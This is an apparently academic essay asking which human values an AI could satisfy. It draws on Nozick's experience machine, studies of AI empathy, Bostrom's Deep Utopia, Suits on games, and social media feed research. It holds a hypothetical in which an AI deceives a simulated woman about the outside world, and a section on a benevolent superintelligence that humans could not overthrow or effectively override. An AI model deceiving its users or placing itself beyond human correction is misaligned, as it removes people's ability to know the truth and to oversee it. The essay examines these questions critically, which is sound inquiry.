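### One life in four versions

Nozick's example leaves open details that affect how much is missing from a life in a virtual world. One philosopher who has defended caring about reality for its own sake identifies four: whether the other people in the virtual world are conscious, how wrong the user is about that world, how wrong she is about the world outside, and whether she knows she is in a simulation.

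Take a woman who teaches in a village school, is happily married, and spends her weekends trying to work out why the river floods. An AI could give her this life in at least four ways:

| Version | Are the other people conscious? | Is she wrong about the simulated world? | Is she wrong about the world outside? | Does she know it's a simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The puppet village | No | Yes, about nearly everything | Yes | No |
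| The empty village | No | Only about the people | Yes | No |
| The secret village | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The open village | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In the puppet village, her husband and pupils are crude images that vanish when she looks away, and the AI makes her find them convincing. Her measurements of the river are false even within the simulation, because the AI invents them instead of taking them from a simulated river. It also slips errors into her reasoning so that her theory seems to work. Nozick complained that the user of the machine doesn't do anything, isn't any particular sort of person, and has no contact with a reality that people didn't make. All of this is true of her. She teaches nobody and explains no floods. She may seem patient, but the AI could be adjusting her temper as well as her reasoning. Chalmers's view doesn't help her much either, because the digital objects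 around her aren't what she takes them to be.

In the empty village, the AI runs a proper model of the river and leaves her mind alone. Her theory can now correctly predict the simulated floods, and if it does, she worked it out herself. The complaint that she does nothing no longer applies to the river, but it still applies to her teaching and her marriage. She is also a definite sort of person, because she chooses how to respond to a slow pupil, but no child benefits from her patience. (This assumes that the villagers are simple enough not to be conscious. Some philosophers think that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be.)

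In the secret village, the other people are conscious. They might be humans connected to the same computer, or simulated people, if simulated people can have experiences. The teacher really does teach children to read, and she really is married to someone. Her everyday beliefs may also be true. When she says there is milk in the fridge, she means the only kind of milk she has ever known, and that milk is there. The only one of Nozick's complaints that still applies is that everyone in the village is mistaken about what underlies their world.

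How bad this mistake is depends on what she values. It would hardly affect her work on the river. But if she were a physicist trying to find the most basic laws of nature, or a nun who had given her life to the creator of the world, she would be mistaken about the thing she cared about most, and she might be horrified to learn of it.

Everybody in the open village knows the truth and can leave, so it meets the requirement in Nozick's later book that we be connected to what is true. His only remaining objection is that a man-made reality is no deeper than its builders made it. This objection seems mild, because people in cities already spend most of their time among things other people made, and the teacher can always go outside the village to look for something deeper.

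She could know that she is in a simulation and still be wrong about the world outside. An AI might tell her, falsely, that a war has destroyed it. She would then be staying because of a lie, even though nothing inside the village was hidden from her.

Even the open village can't fulfil every value she might bring to it. Suppose she grew up in a real valley, where a flood drowned her brother, and she studies rivers to protect the people who still live there. Explaining the virtual river protects them only if somebody uses her theory outside the village. She has a real life in the village, but her value is about a particular place that isn't in it.

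Making the other villagers conscious also brings back the conflicts of values that Yampolskiy's separate universes were meant to avoid. The teacher has no marriage if her husband is a puppet, but a conscious husband has values of his own and may one day want to live somewhere else.

### A perfect copy of someone

Suppose the sailor drowns, and an AI builds a perfect duplicate of him, with all his memories, who comes home to his mother. She is overjoyed. The duplicate gives her much more than a forged letter would, since he is conscious and believes he is her son. But her desire is still unmet, because she wanted *her son* to be safe and he drowned.

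The duplicate has all the qualities she loved in her son, but she didn't love only those qualities. If the AI made the duplicate while her son was still alive and offered to take her son away, she would refuse. She would also refuse if the duplicate were slightly kinder and funnier. If she loved only a list of qualities, she should be indifferent to the first offer and eager to accept the second. His qualities may explain how she came to love him (though most parents love their babies before they have many), but the person she loves is the one she brought up. The duplicate remembers learning to sail with her, but that happened to her son before the duplicate existed.

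A philosopher who follows Parfit might resist part of this. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories and character, which a replica could provide. On that view, a copy made from the son's brain just before he drowned might preserve most of what matters, and his mother should be less upset than she is. This argument treats the AI as having come close to saving him, rather than as having made a good enough imitation, so it does not support a duplicate that the AI put together from photographs and old messages.

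People are attached to particular objects too, and from an early age. In an experiment published in 2008, the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could make an exact copy of anything placed inside it, then let them choose between the original and the copy. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as the toy they slept with, than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. In another experiment, children often thought an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II was worth more than its copy, but they didn't show this preference for another kind of valuable object.

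The children seem to have cared about an object's history, which a perfect copy doesn't share. A child might also refuse a copy because she suspects that the machine has missed something, such as the smell, but that would explain less about the children's responses to the Queen's possessions, which they had never handled. The experiment makes it unlikely that people learn this preference from philosophers, though it doesn't show that the preference is reasonable. A copy doesn't fulfil a child's desire to have her own bear back, but an AI could still help her by finding it.

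### Can an AI be a friend?

Unlike a duplicate of the sailor, the AI systems that many people now turn to for company are probably not people. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, cite surveys in which 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI as a conversation partner and a third of people in Britain had used it for emotional support.

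Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe the dispute over whether support from an AI is worth having. Defenders say that we should ask how the recipient feels, and that calling the support "fake" isn't helpful. An AI doesn't get tired of listening, is available to people who have nobody else, and gives replies of consistent quality. Critics say that an AI has no feelings to share and no real wish to relieve anyone's suffering, so its expressions of sympathy are fake and perhaps deceptive. They add that human sympathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that she matters.

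The defenders argue mainly from felt satisfaction, but an AI can actually provide some parts of friendship. A man who rehearses an apology to his brother with a chatbot may get good advice, and the apology may go better. If he values having somewhere to put his thoughts in order, the chatbot gives him that.

He doesn't have everything people usually want from a friend. Aristotle said that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and that each knows the other does. If nothing in the AI wants anything for the man's sake, he doesn't have this goodwill, however warm the replies are. People also often value being needed by their friends, and he can't do much for the AI, such as lend it money or sit with it in hospital.

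The main question is whether an AI could care about him. It might be disposed to promote his good, and so desire it in the broad sense, even if nothing mattered to it. If an AI were conscious and glad when things went well for him, most of the objection would disappear. Its designers would have made it care, but parents' love for their children has outside causes too, and we don't call that fake. A better objection is that the company running the AI could redirect its concern overnight. If the AI's loyalty depends on a subscription, it is not much of a friend, and neither would a human be on those terms.

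Friendship with an AI also raises a new version of the question about copies. A child knows which bear is hers, but it's much less clear what someone loves when he loves a chatbot. It might be the program, the copy running now, or the record of their conversations. If the company moves the record to a new program, he may not know whether his friend has survived.

### The same words from a person or a machine

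Psychologists have tested how much the source of support matters by changing who people think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation in their own lives. Each person received a reply from a human or from Microsoft's Bing Chat, labelled correctly or incorrectly as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard if they believed an AI had written the reply. According to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people with correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by the human and the AI.

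Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote the replies, and the researchers varied only whether they were labelled as human or AI. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and then read a reply. Those who thought another participant had written it found it more empathic than those who thought an AI had, by about a third of a standard deviation. Across the studies, the label mattered most when the reply emphasised sharing people's feelings and caring about them. People also rated replies labelled as human lower if they suspected the writer had used AI.

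A student replication found a slightly larger effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, used a newer model and analysed the answers of 272 people. After she removed outliers, the average rating was 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label. Both groups still thought the replies were very empathic.

Festor and colleagues got a different result with relationship advice. Participants each rated five pieces of advice from a set of 100, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Among 641 people, labelling the advice as human or AI had no significant effect on any rating, but nearly a third of the original sample couldn't correctly recall what they had been told. A second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. The AI label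 also reduced ratings of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08, but had no significant effect on the other kinds of empathy measured. In both experiments, people thought the AI's advice was better than the human advice, whatever the label.

These participants were reading advice meant for somebody else rather than being comforted themselves, so they had less reason to care who had written it. The question about emotional empathy asked whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences, so a lower score from someone who believed the author was an AI may just be an accurate answer.

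The AI label can also help. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a university bookshop and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. They then described the incident to a supporter, and all heard the same recorded message of support. People who thought the message came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73) than people who thought it came from a coworker. A study of 1,099 people found a similar difference when the human supporter was a stranger on a helpline.

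### Valuing the source or expecting less

The lower ratings under an AI label might mean that people value sympathy from a person. They might also mean that people expect an AI to be bad at sympathy and read its words less generously. Raveendhran and Foulk found this expectation among 199 people, who rated the capacity for empathy they expected at an average of 6.41 out of 7 for humans and 2.69 for AI. People may also distrust AI more generally. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people rated medical advice as both less empathic and less reliable, by about the same amount, when the label mentioned AI. A wish for human company wouldn't explain the lower reliability ratings.

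"Expecting less" can mean two things, though. A reader may expect the words to be worse, and if identical words then seem worse to her, she is biased. Or she may expect that nobody behind the words cares about her. This second expectation is compatible with valuing the source, since it would disappoint someone who wants to be cared about. It also explains why a person who has just been humiliated might prefer an AI, if she believes nobody is there to judge her. The finding that the label matters most for replies about sharing and caring fits the second expectation, but a biased reader might also be most suspicious of an AI when it claims to care.

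Choices are better evidence than ratings here. Wenger and colleagues let people choose between human and AI replies, and told them truthfully which was which. In three studies, people imagined a series of 16 or 20 events and chose a reply to each. They chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, although they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard. In a fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, knowing they would receive real replies to some of them. They chose a human 58 per cent of the time, and again preferred the AI's replies when they read them.

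If people chose humans only because they expected worse replies from an AI, we would expect them to switch as they noticed that the AI's replies were better. Many didn't, which suggests they wanted something from a human other than a better reply. But the preference for humans was modest, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. Wenger and colleagues point out that the preference may reflect a general aversion to algorithms. All the human writers were strangers, so we can learn little from the results about how an AI compares with an old friend.

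Letting people get used to an AI's replies for several months could further separate the explanations. If the effect of the label then disappeared, low expectations would probably have caused most of it. If people came to trust the AI's words completely and still wanted a person, they would presumably value the person and not only the words.

Labelling experiments cannot show that the actual source matters apart from what people believe about it. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, everyone who believed the author was human was mistaken, and on average they felt better supported than those who knew the truth. Suppose one of them wanted another person to spend a minute thinking about her trouble. Nobody had, but she believed somebody had when she gave her rating.

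Such a mistake can have practical consequences. A lonely man who knows he has no friends may join a choir, but if a chatbot has convinced him that he has one, he may stay at home. Zhao mentions earlier survey research in which people who used AI companions more tended to have lower well-being, though they also reported emotional support and less loneliness. These findings don't show whether the companions were displacing human friends or unhappy people were more likely to use them.

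## Are there values that no AI could satisfy?

An artificial friend may disappoint because nobody has yet built an AI that cares about anyone, but a better AI might care. To find values that no AI could satisfy, however capable, suppose an AI could bring about any physically possible state of the world. It could cure every disease, raise a mountain range, or move a woman to the top of Everest in a second.

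Even this AI's power has limits. Some come from the laws of nature. An astronomer may want to know this afternoon what a star a thousand light years away looks like today, but the AI can't find out for her, because no signal travels faster than light. Other limits come from logic and would hold under any laws of nature. A geometer may want to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass, but mathematicians proved in 1882 that this can't be done.

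If two people each want more descendants than anyone else, they can't both get their wish, however much time they have. A wish for a fixed number of descendants can be easier to satisfy than it sounds. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson mentions the ancient hope of having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky. A commenter replied that only about 5,000 stars are visible at night, and a family could have that many descendants given enough time.

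### More people than places

A *positional good* is something whose value to its holder depends on others having less of it, such as first place. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Nick Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add 20 metres to his, and so on. Economic growth can't satisfy them both, and an AI that built yachts for free would only let them overtake each other faster.

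Suppose 100 people share a world, and each values being among its top ten runners, in the sense of being faster than at least 90 of the others. If we rank them by speed, the runner in place *r* is faster than at most 100 − *r* people. To have what she values, she needs

100 − *r* ≥ 90, so *r* ≤ 10

At most ten of them can be fulfilled, however well the AI trains everyone. Doubling everybody's speed leaves the ranking as it was. Making them all equally fast is worse, because then nobody is faster than anybody. (If each runner wanted only that nobody should be ahead of her, a tie between all 100 would satisfy them all.)

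The AI could put any one of these runners in the top ten by training her or slowing the others down. The example therefore leaves open whether an AI could satisfy any single value we choose, but it refutes the claim that an AI could satisfy everybody's values together. Much of the original argument's appeal came from the thought that an AI could do this without taking anything away from anyone.

One reply is that the AI could organise more contests. Ten sports with ten top places each would give everyone a place. This would please people who want to be good at something, but a woman who loves running may not care about being one of the ten best jugglers. The runners could also take turns, with each in the top ten for about 36 days a year. To arrange that, the AI would have to weaken the faster runners on schedule, and few runners would be proud of a place they got that way.

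The AI could also give each runner a private simulation in which she beats everyone. If her opponents are puppets, she gets only felt satisfaction, because she wanted to be faster than 90 particular people and her rank among them hasn't changed. The AI might instead give her conscious opponents whom she really would beat. But giving each of the 100 runners 90 slower rivals would take 9,000 new people, and if they wanted to win too, far more people would have unfulfilled values than before. Creating people who don't mind losing would fulfil the value of a runner who just wants to be faster than most people around her, but not that of a runner who wants to beat her existing rivals.

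The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes light of the problem in his *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, saying that people who miss out on scarce status symbols would have to settle for "planet-sized palaces and eternal bliss". He is probably right that they would have little to complain about, but they would still lack what they wanted, just as a defeated presidential candidate with a generous pension would still not be president.

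Hanson thinks Bostrom has written for people much like himself and says little about honour, or about enjoying the lamentations of the people one has conquered. A conqueror who values that enjoyment needs victims who really lament, so his value conflicts directly with theirs, not just over rank. The argument was about any value a person might have, so his counts too, even though most of us would be glad if an AI refused to help him.

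### A climb of one's own

An AI can put a woman on the summit of Everest, but she won't have climbed it herself. Alexander points out that we can see the difference without advanced technology, since people could hire a helicopter today and everyone knows that would be cheating.

The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why in *The Elements of Sport* (1973). He argued that every game has a *pre-lusory goal* (from *ludus*, the Latin for "game"), a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The game's *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of reaching this goal, and a player has to reach it by permitted means to win. Shooting a boxer would keep him down for the count of ten, for example, but it wouldn't win the match. The player must also accept the rules just because they make the activity possible, which Suits called the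 *lusory attitude*. He summarized playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suits imagined a conversation between two travellers, Smith and Jones. Smith wants to go from A to C to hear a concert, and is annoyed by a rule that forbids him to go through B, the quickest way. Jones supports the rule. He has no great interest in being at C. He wants to get there from A *without going through B*, and before Robinson does. An AI that instantly moved both men to C would give Smith what he wanted but ruin the race for Jones.

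The climber is like Jones. Being at the top is only her pre-lusory goal, and she values getting there by her own effort. A more powerful AI would not help, because she has to make the ascent herself. The AI can still improve her training and her boots, just as it could teach the chemist without making the discovery for her.

Yudkowsky discusses how much help is too much in *Free to Optimize*. Suppose an AI wants you to make at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, and gives you the missing $250. You seem to have made 99.975 per cent of the money. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the whole million. Now compare an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do:

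| The AI's policy | Your total if you earn nothing | Your total if you earn $999,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Make up the difference to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Give $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives the hard worker 4,000 times as much money as the first, but it interferes less with her control of her own life because every dollar she earns changes her total. The first AI chose to give her $250 by predicting how much she would work, and it would have chosen a different amount if it had predicted less work. Yudkowsky imagines an objector who says that this AI only handed over $250 and left, so anyone who then stopped working would end up with $250. That is true once the money has changed hands, but it leaves out how the AI chose the amount.

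A commenter suggested considering what the AI would have done if the person had put in more or less effort. This seems right, and it gives the climber a way to tell good help from bad. Better boots make the climb easier, but she still won't reach the top without trying. An AI that steadied each foothold exactly as much as she needed would get her there however badly she climbed, so the climb would hardly be her own achievement, even if she never noticed the help.

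Some climbers also think an ascent doesn't count without real danger. An AI that would catch anyone who fell removes that danger, even if no one falls. Alexander likes Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. But he asks what should happen if she changes her mind and calls for help. If the AI would rescue her, she was never in much danger, but if it wouldn't, it must honor her earlier request and let her die while she begs to be saved.

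Alexander also doubts that sport would survive in a world that understood it completely. He imagines a computer that has data on each weightlifter's genes and training and can predict exactly how much he will lift next year. A few people with perfect genes would compete to follow the perfect programme, and one would lose his chance of winning by missing a session for his mother's funeral. The competition would certainly be dull without suspense, but the athletes would still have to do the lifting. Most people who run marathons already know that they won't win and roughly what their time will be, and they value running the distance anyway.

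### Being needed

The climber values her effort even though nobody needs her to reach the summit. Other people value being needed. A doctor may want to save lives, and also want some of those lives to have depended on her. If an AI can cure everyone faster and more safely, she can go on seeing patients, but none of them would die without her.

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls this condition *post-instrumental*, meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review explains that Bostrom distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which machines do all the paid work, from *deep redundancy*, in which they are also better than us at the things we do for ourselves. Under deep redundancy, we would not need to exercise, because tiny machines could condition our bodies while we slept, or to study, because an AI could edit knowledge directly into our brains.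 Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by developing a culture of leisure, and most of his book is about deep redundancy.

His simplest answer is *artificial purpose*, which people create by setting themselves goals and restricting how they may reach them. His example in the Clearer Thinking interview is golf, where players make it part of the goal to use a club rather than carry the ball to the hole. This is close to Suits's definition of a game. Suits also denied that games are less serious than other activities. He thought people play partly to develop abilities that ordinary life has no use for, such as a good golf swing, and that work is serious mostly because it makes possible the things we value for themselves. Artificial purposes could therefore fill a life with real achievements, but they don't make anyone needed, so the doctor won't see golf as a substitute.

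Bostrom next suggests that other people's preferences can create real purposes. If one person wants a friend to do something herself, and the friend cares about him, only she can give him what he wants. In Alexander's version, person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest. If A can't be sad on demand, technology can make him sad. B then has to make the climb to save A from misery. A agrees because he is doing some good too, by giving B a purpose.

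Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky", and Bostrom calls his own reduced version "a bit hokey perhaps". The arrangement works in one respect, because A really will be sad if B stays at home. But A is like a man who lights fires so that his friend can be a firefighter. The fires and the danger are real, but someone who wanted to be a firefighter because towns need protecting would be appalled to learn how the fires started. A could also end his own sadness by giving up the pledge, or the AI could end it for him. He refuses this easier cure only so that B's climb will be necessary.

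The more ordinary examples are better. The Independent reports that Bostrom's defences against futility include making a gift by hand for someone you love. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him, mentions a speech for a wedding. A couple who ask a friend to speak may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote every word, even if the speech was excellent, because they wanted something from her. Alexander's complaint doesn't apply here, since the couple didn't invent the wish to give her something to do. Bostrom similarly argues that a community doesn't continue its traditions by building robots to perform its rituals. So as long as people want things from particular people, an AI can't make everyone redundant.

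This doesn't help the doctor, whose patients want to be well and mostly don't mind who cures them. Yudkowsky says he would be happy for anyone or anything to cure cancer. An AI could keep the doctor necessary only by withholding a cure it could provide and letting people die so that she could be useful, which would presumably horrify her. If she cares about her patients more than about saving them herself, she will tell the AI to cure them and accept losing part of what she valued.

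Bostrom considers a related problem raised by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory says a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good around us, which we could do better in his utopia than now. He also suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its competitors or say how to weigh one kind of value against another. Even if Bostrom is right on both points, the doctor valued producing good, so an AI that gave her beautiful things to appreciate would be compensating her for the loss of that value.

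### A kind master

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might one day take control and that, if we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that we would not be free even if these computers treated us perfectly.

He relies on the *republican* theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit developed from Roman and later ideas about citizenship. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) repeats the traditional example of a slave, who is unfree no matter how much the master lets him do. A slave with an easygoing master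 will also tend to behave in ways that keep the master easygoing, and *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that the master therefore controls the slave without ever interfering.

A superintelligent AI could interfere in anything we do. Sparrow argues that it would be a dictator even if it were benevolent. Asking us what we want and listening carefully wouldn't be enough to change this. In a free republic, a government that fails to convince its citizens can lose power, because they are ultimately able to overthrow it, but we couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also applies what Pettit calls the *eyeball test*, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who know that they survive only because an AI allows it would have a strong incentive to pander to it.

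Suppose a woman values not being at anyone's mercy. The AI might try to satisfy her by making itself unable to act against people's interests. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve human freedom if it were possible, but he doubts that we could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something incapable of wanting to harm us would count as an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks the second doubt is weak when the restrictions are small, because a decent person may be incapable of wanting to torture a child and is still an agent.

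It is harder to say who would control the bonds. An AI with a fixed idea of our interests may keep acting on it after we no longer agree. A power to override the AI helps only if people can use it in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares such an AI with an independent central bank, which doesn't dominate citizens partly because legislators understand what it does and can change its mandate. A formal power to override is not enough when the overseers are far less capable than the AI. And if only a small group had a working override, the woman would be at the mercy of that group.

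The AI could instead withdraw. The beneficial superintelligence that Yudkowsky tries to picture in *What I Think, If Not Why* sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. In *Free to Optimize* he says the rules should be stable and simple enough that people can use them for their own purposes. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know gravity has no exceptions, but they would pray to anything in the world that resembled a god. With better rules and no god to interfere, people would be left to steer their own lives.

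Leaving ends the AI's domination only if it can't come back, because an AI that could return at will would still be a master. But once it is gone for good, it can't rescue a sailor next year or satisfy a value that someone forms after it leaves. An AI could therefore satisfy this woman's value, but not while it keeps the unlimited power that the argument relies on. Binding the AI has the same effect, because an AI that can't act against her interests can no longer bring about every physically possible state of the world.

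Luck objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since a perfectly good God could interfere in our choices and we couldn't stop him. He rejects the assumption that we ought to want complete freedom. In one of his examples, a decadent future humanity decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that can't act against human interests has to let this happen, while a friendly AI that dominates us can prevent it. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with something stopping us for the right reasons. He compares this to childhood, since children need parents with some uncontrolled power over them.

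His examples make it plausible that a good dominator could be better for the world than none. But they show at most that the woman should want something else. If she still values not being at anyone's mercy, an AI that has her at its mercy doesn't fulfil this value, however good its reasons. Many people don't share this value. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Others think freedom means only that nobody actually prevents them from doing what they want, and a friendly AI could easily give them that.

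### Values about the past

Suppose a man's brother died in prison for a crime he didn't commit. An AI could find the real culprit, clear the brother's name and redesign the courts so that no one was wrongly convicted again. The man would value all of this, but he also cares about his brother having had a just life, and no later event can give him one. Even a time machine might not help, because the same conviction can't both have happened and not have happened.

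This seems to be a value rather than just a regret, even though no one can affect it any more. The woman who values her grandparents' happiness can't affect that either, and her value is fulfilled because they were happy. If one fact about the past can fulfil a value, another can leave a value unfulfilled for ever, and the AI can do nothing in either case.

Values can also be partly about the past. A climber who wants to be the first person to reach the top of Everest is too late, because Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay did it in 1953. The AI could still help people who want to be first at something, such as climbing a mountain on another planet.

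Promises to the dead are a more hopeful case, because the living can still keep them. Alexander's example is a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. He counts remembering her among the best purposes that might survive in Bostrom's utopia, because nobody invented it to keep people busy. An AI could preserve her letters and tell her great-grandchildren how she lived, but it can't remember her for them. It also can't release them from the duty if they find it tiresome. Someone who makes a promise can usually ask the recipient to release them from it, but their grandmother is dead. A duplicate of her might say she didn't mind, but they didn't promise the duplicate anything.

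### Trying to be spontaneous

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster also discussed "states that are essentially by-products", which come about only as side effects of actions people do for other reasons. A man who decides to be spontaneous at a party, for example, will watch himself to see how he is doing, and so won't be spontaneous. Trying harder can also make a person less likely to fall asleep or forget someone.

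An AI could produce such states on purpose, even though the man can't produce them in himself. He fails because he has to aim at spontaneity and stop thinking about it at the same time, but someone else can do the aiming for him. A friend might pull him onto the dance floor before he has time to think, and an AI might seat him next to somebody who makes him laugh. He could spoil this by wondering all evening what the AI had arranged. To avoid that, he might agree beforehand to let it choose an evening without telling him which.

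An AI that went further and stimulated his brain until he made a joke would not have made him spontaneous, since he would only be saying what it had decided he should say. The difficult case is an AI that leaves his brain alone but knows him so well that it seats him beside the one guest who will prompt a particular joke. The joke still comes from him, and he hadn't planned it. That is enough if he just wanted to stop monitoring himself, but not if he wanted an evening that nobody had scripted.

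Some people value an outcome only if it comes about in a particular way. A teacher may want her pupils to respect her because she teaches well. If an AI altered their brains to make them respect her, they would do so because of the alteration. It could instead help her explain fractions better and let the pupils make up their own minds. A couple may treasure having met by pure accident. An AI could hold more parties, where some guests would meet and fall in love, but it couldn't deliberately introduce two people and also make their meeting an accident.

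Elster's by-products therefore limit how a person can pursue some of his own values more than they limit what an AI can do for him. The exceptions are values that can be satisfied only if nobody planned the result.

### Letting people do it themselves

An AI *satisfies* a value if it brings about what the value is about. It *enables* people to realise a value if it creates conditions in which they can bring this about themselves. For example, it satisfies a hungry man's desire for dinner by cooking, and enables him to become a cook by teaching him. An AI can enable people to realise many of the values that it can't satisfy itself. It can't climb the mountain for the woman or write the friend's wedding speech, but it can make sure they have the time, health and skill to do it.

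Enabling usually leaves open the possibility of failure, but the AI doesn't have to make failure likely. It could find a mountain that it is almost certain the woman can climb, as a good teacher chooses problems that a pupil can solve. She would still reach the top because of what she did, and she wouldn't have reached it if she had stayed in her tent. The AI would go wrong only if it was ready to get her to the top whatever she did, so it can offer her an excellent chance of success but can't guarantee it.

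An AI can't satisfy every value by enabling people to act for themselves. Nobody can construct the square the geometer wants, so the AI can't create the conditions for constructing it. Even with fair races and excellent coaching, 90 of the 100 runners will finish outside the top ten. The man whose brother died in prison can't give his brother a just life now, even with help.

The doctor and the woman who wants no master are different cases, because it is logically possible for an AI to leave diseases for doctors to cure or to give up its power over people. It can fulfil these values by doing less, but then other people lose what it would have done for them. If the AI vanishes so that the woman has no master, the doctor's patients also lose their cures, unless the AI has left doctors able to provide them.

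## Can values be told apart from wants in practice?

An AI that leaves a climber to make her own ascent, but cures a patient without waiting for his doctor, has to know what each of them values. Most of the evidence computers collect about people records their choices, such as what they click on, buy or keep watching. This record would be enough if people always chose what they valued. The nurse who takes morphine most evenings does not, but she is hypothetical. Researchers have looked for real people who choose things they don't value, mostly by studying how people use phones and social media.

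### Choices that people try to prevent

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, recruited in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed a program that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the program to set a daily time limit for any app. Once someone reached their limit, the program blocked the app, and they usually couldn't lift the block immediately because changes took effect the next day.

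Nobody paid these participants to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with access to limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than the control group, or 16 per cent less. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. People would have little reason to pay for it unless they expected to make choices they would rather not make.

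The economists also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. App use therefore depends partly on habit, so a company that treats it as a sign of what people want may be measuring a habit that its own product helped to form.

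Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use of the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. People have a self-control problem, in this sense, if they use the apps more than they would have chosen to in advance. The estimate depends on several simplifying assumptions, and the volunteers weren't representative of American adults. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the limits more effective.

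Participants varied widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add more than 100 minutes a day for 13 per cent of participants but less than 10 minutes for 22 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones.

A limit that someone keeps on an app for 12 weeks looks like what Michael Bratman means by a policy. She has decided in advance that wanting another half-hour of videos won't count as a reason to watch them. But setting a limit is also a choice that the experimenters could observe. The conflict they found was between two actions, restricting an app one day and using it the next evening.

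### What a feed shows and what its users ask for

Social media companies mostly rank posts by *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep looking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The users saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one.

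Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked posts very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political posts in that set 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the other set. The engagement ranking also chose posts that expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, even though it matched their stated wishes less well, at least for political posts.

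A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared people's feeds with their values directly. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. They then used a language model to classify the posts in each person's feed by which of these values they expressed. Finally, they compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30 on average. The values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a second study the score for Republicans was slightly positive.

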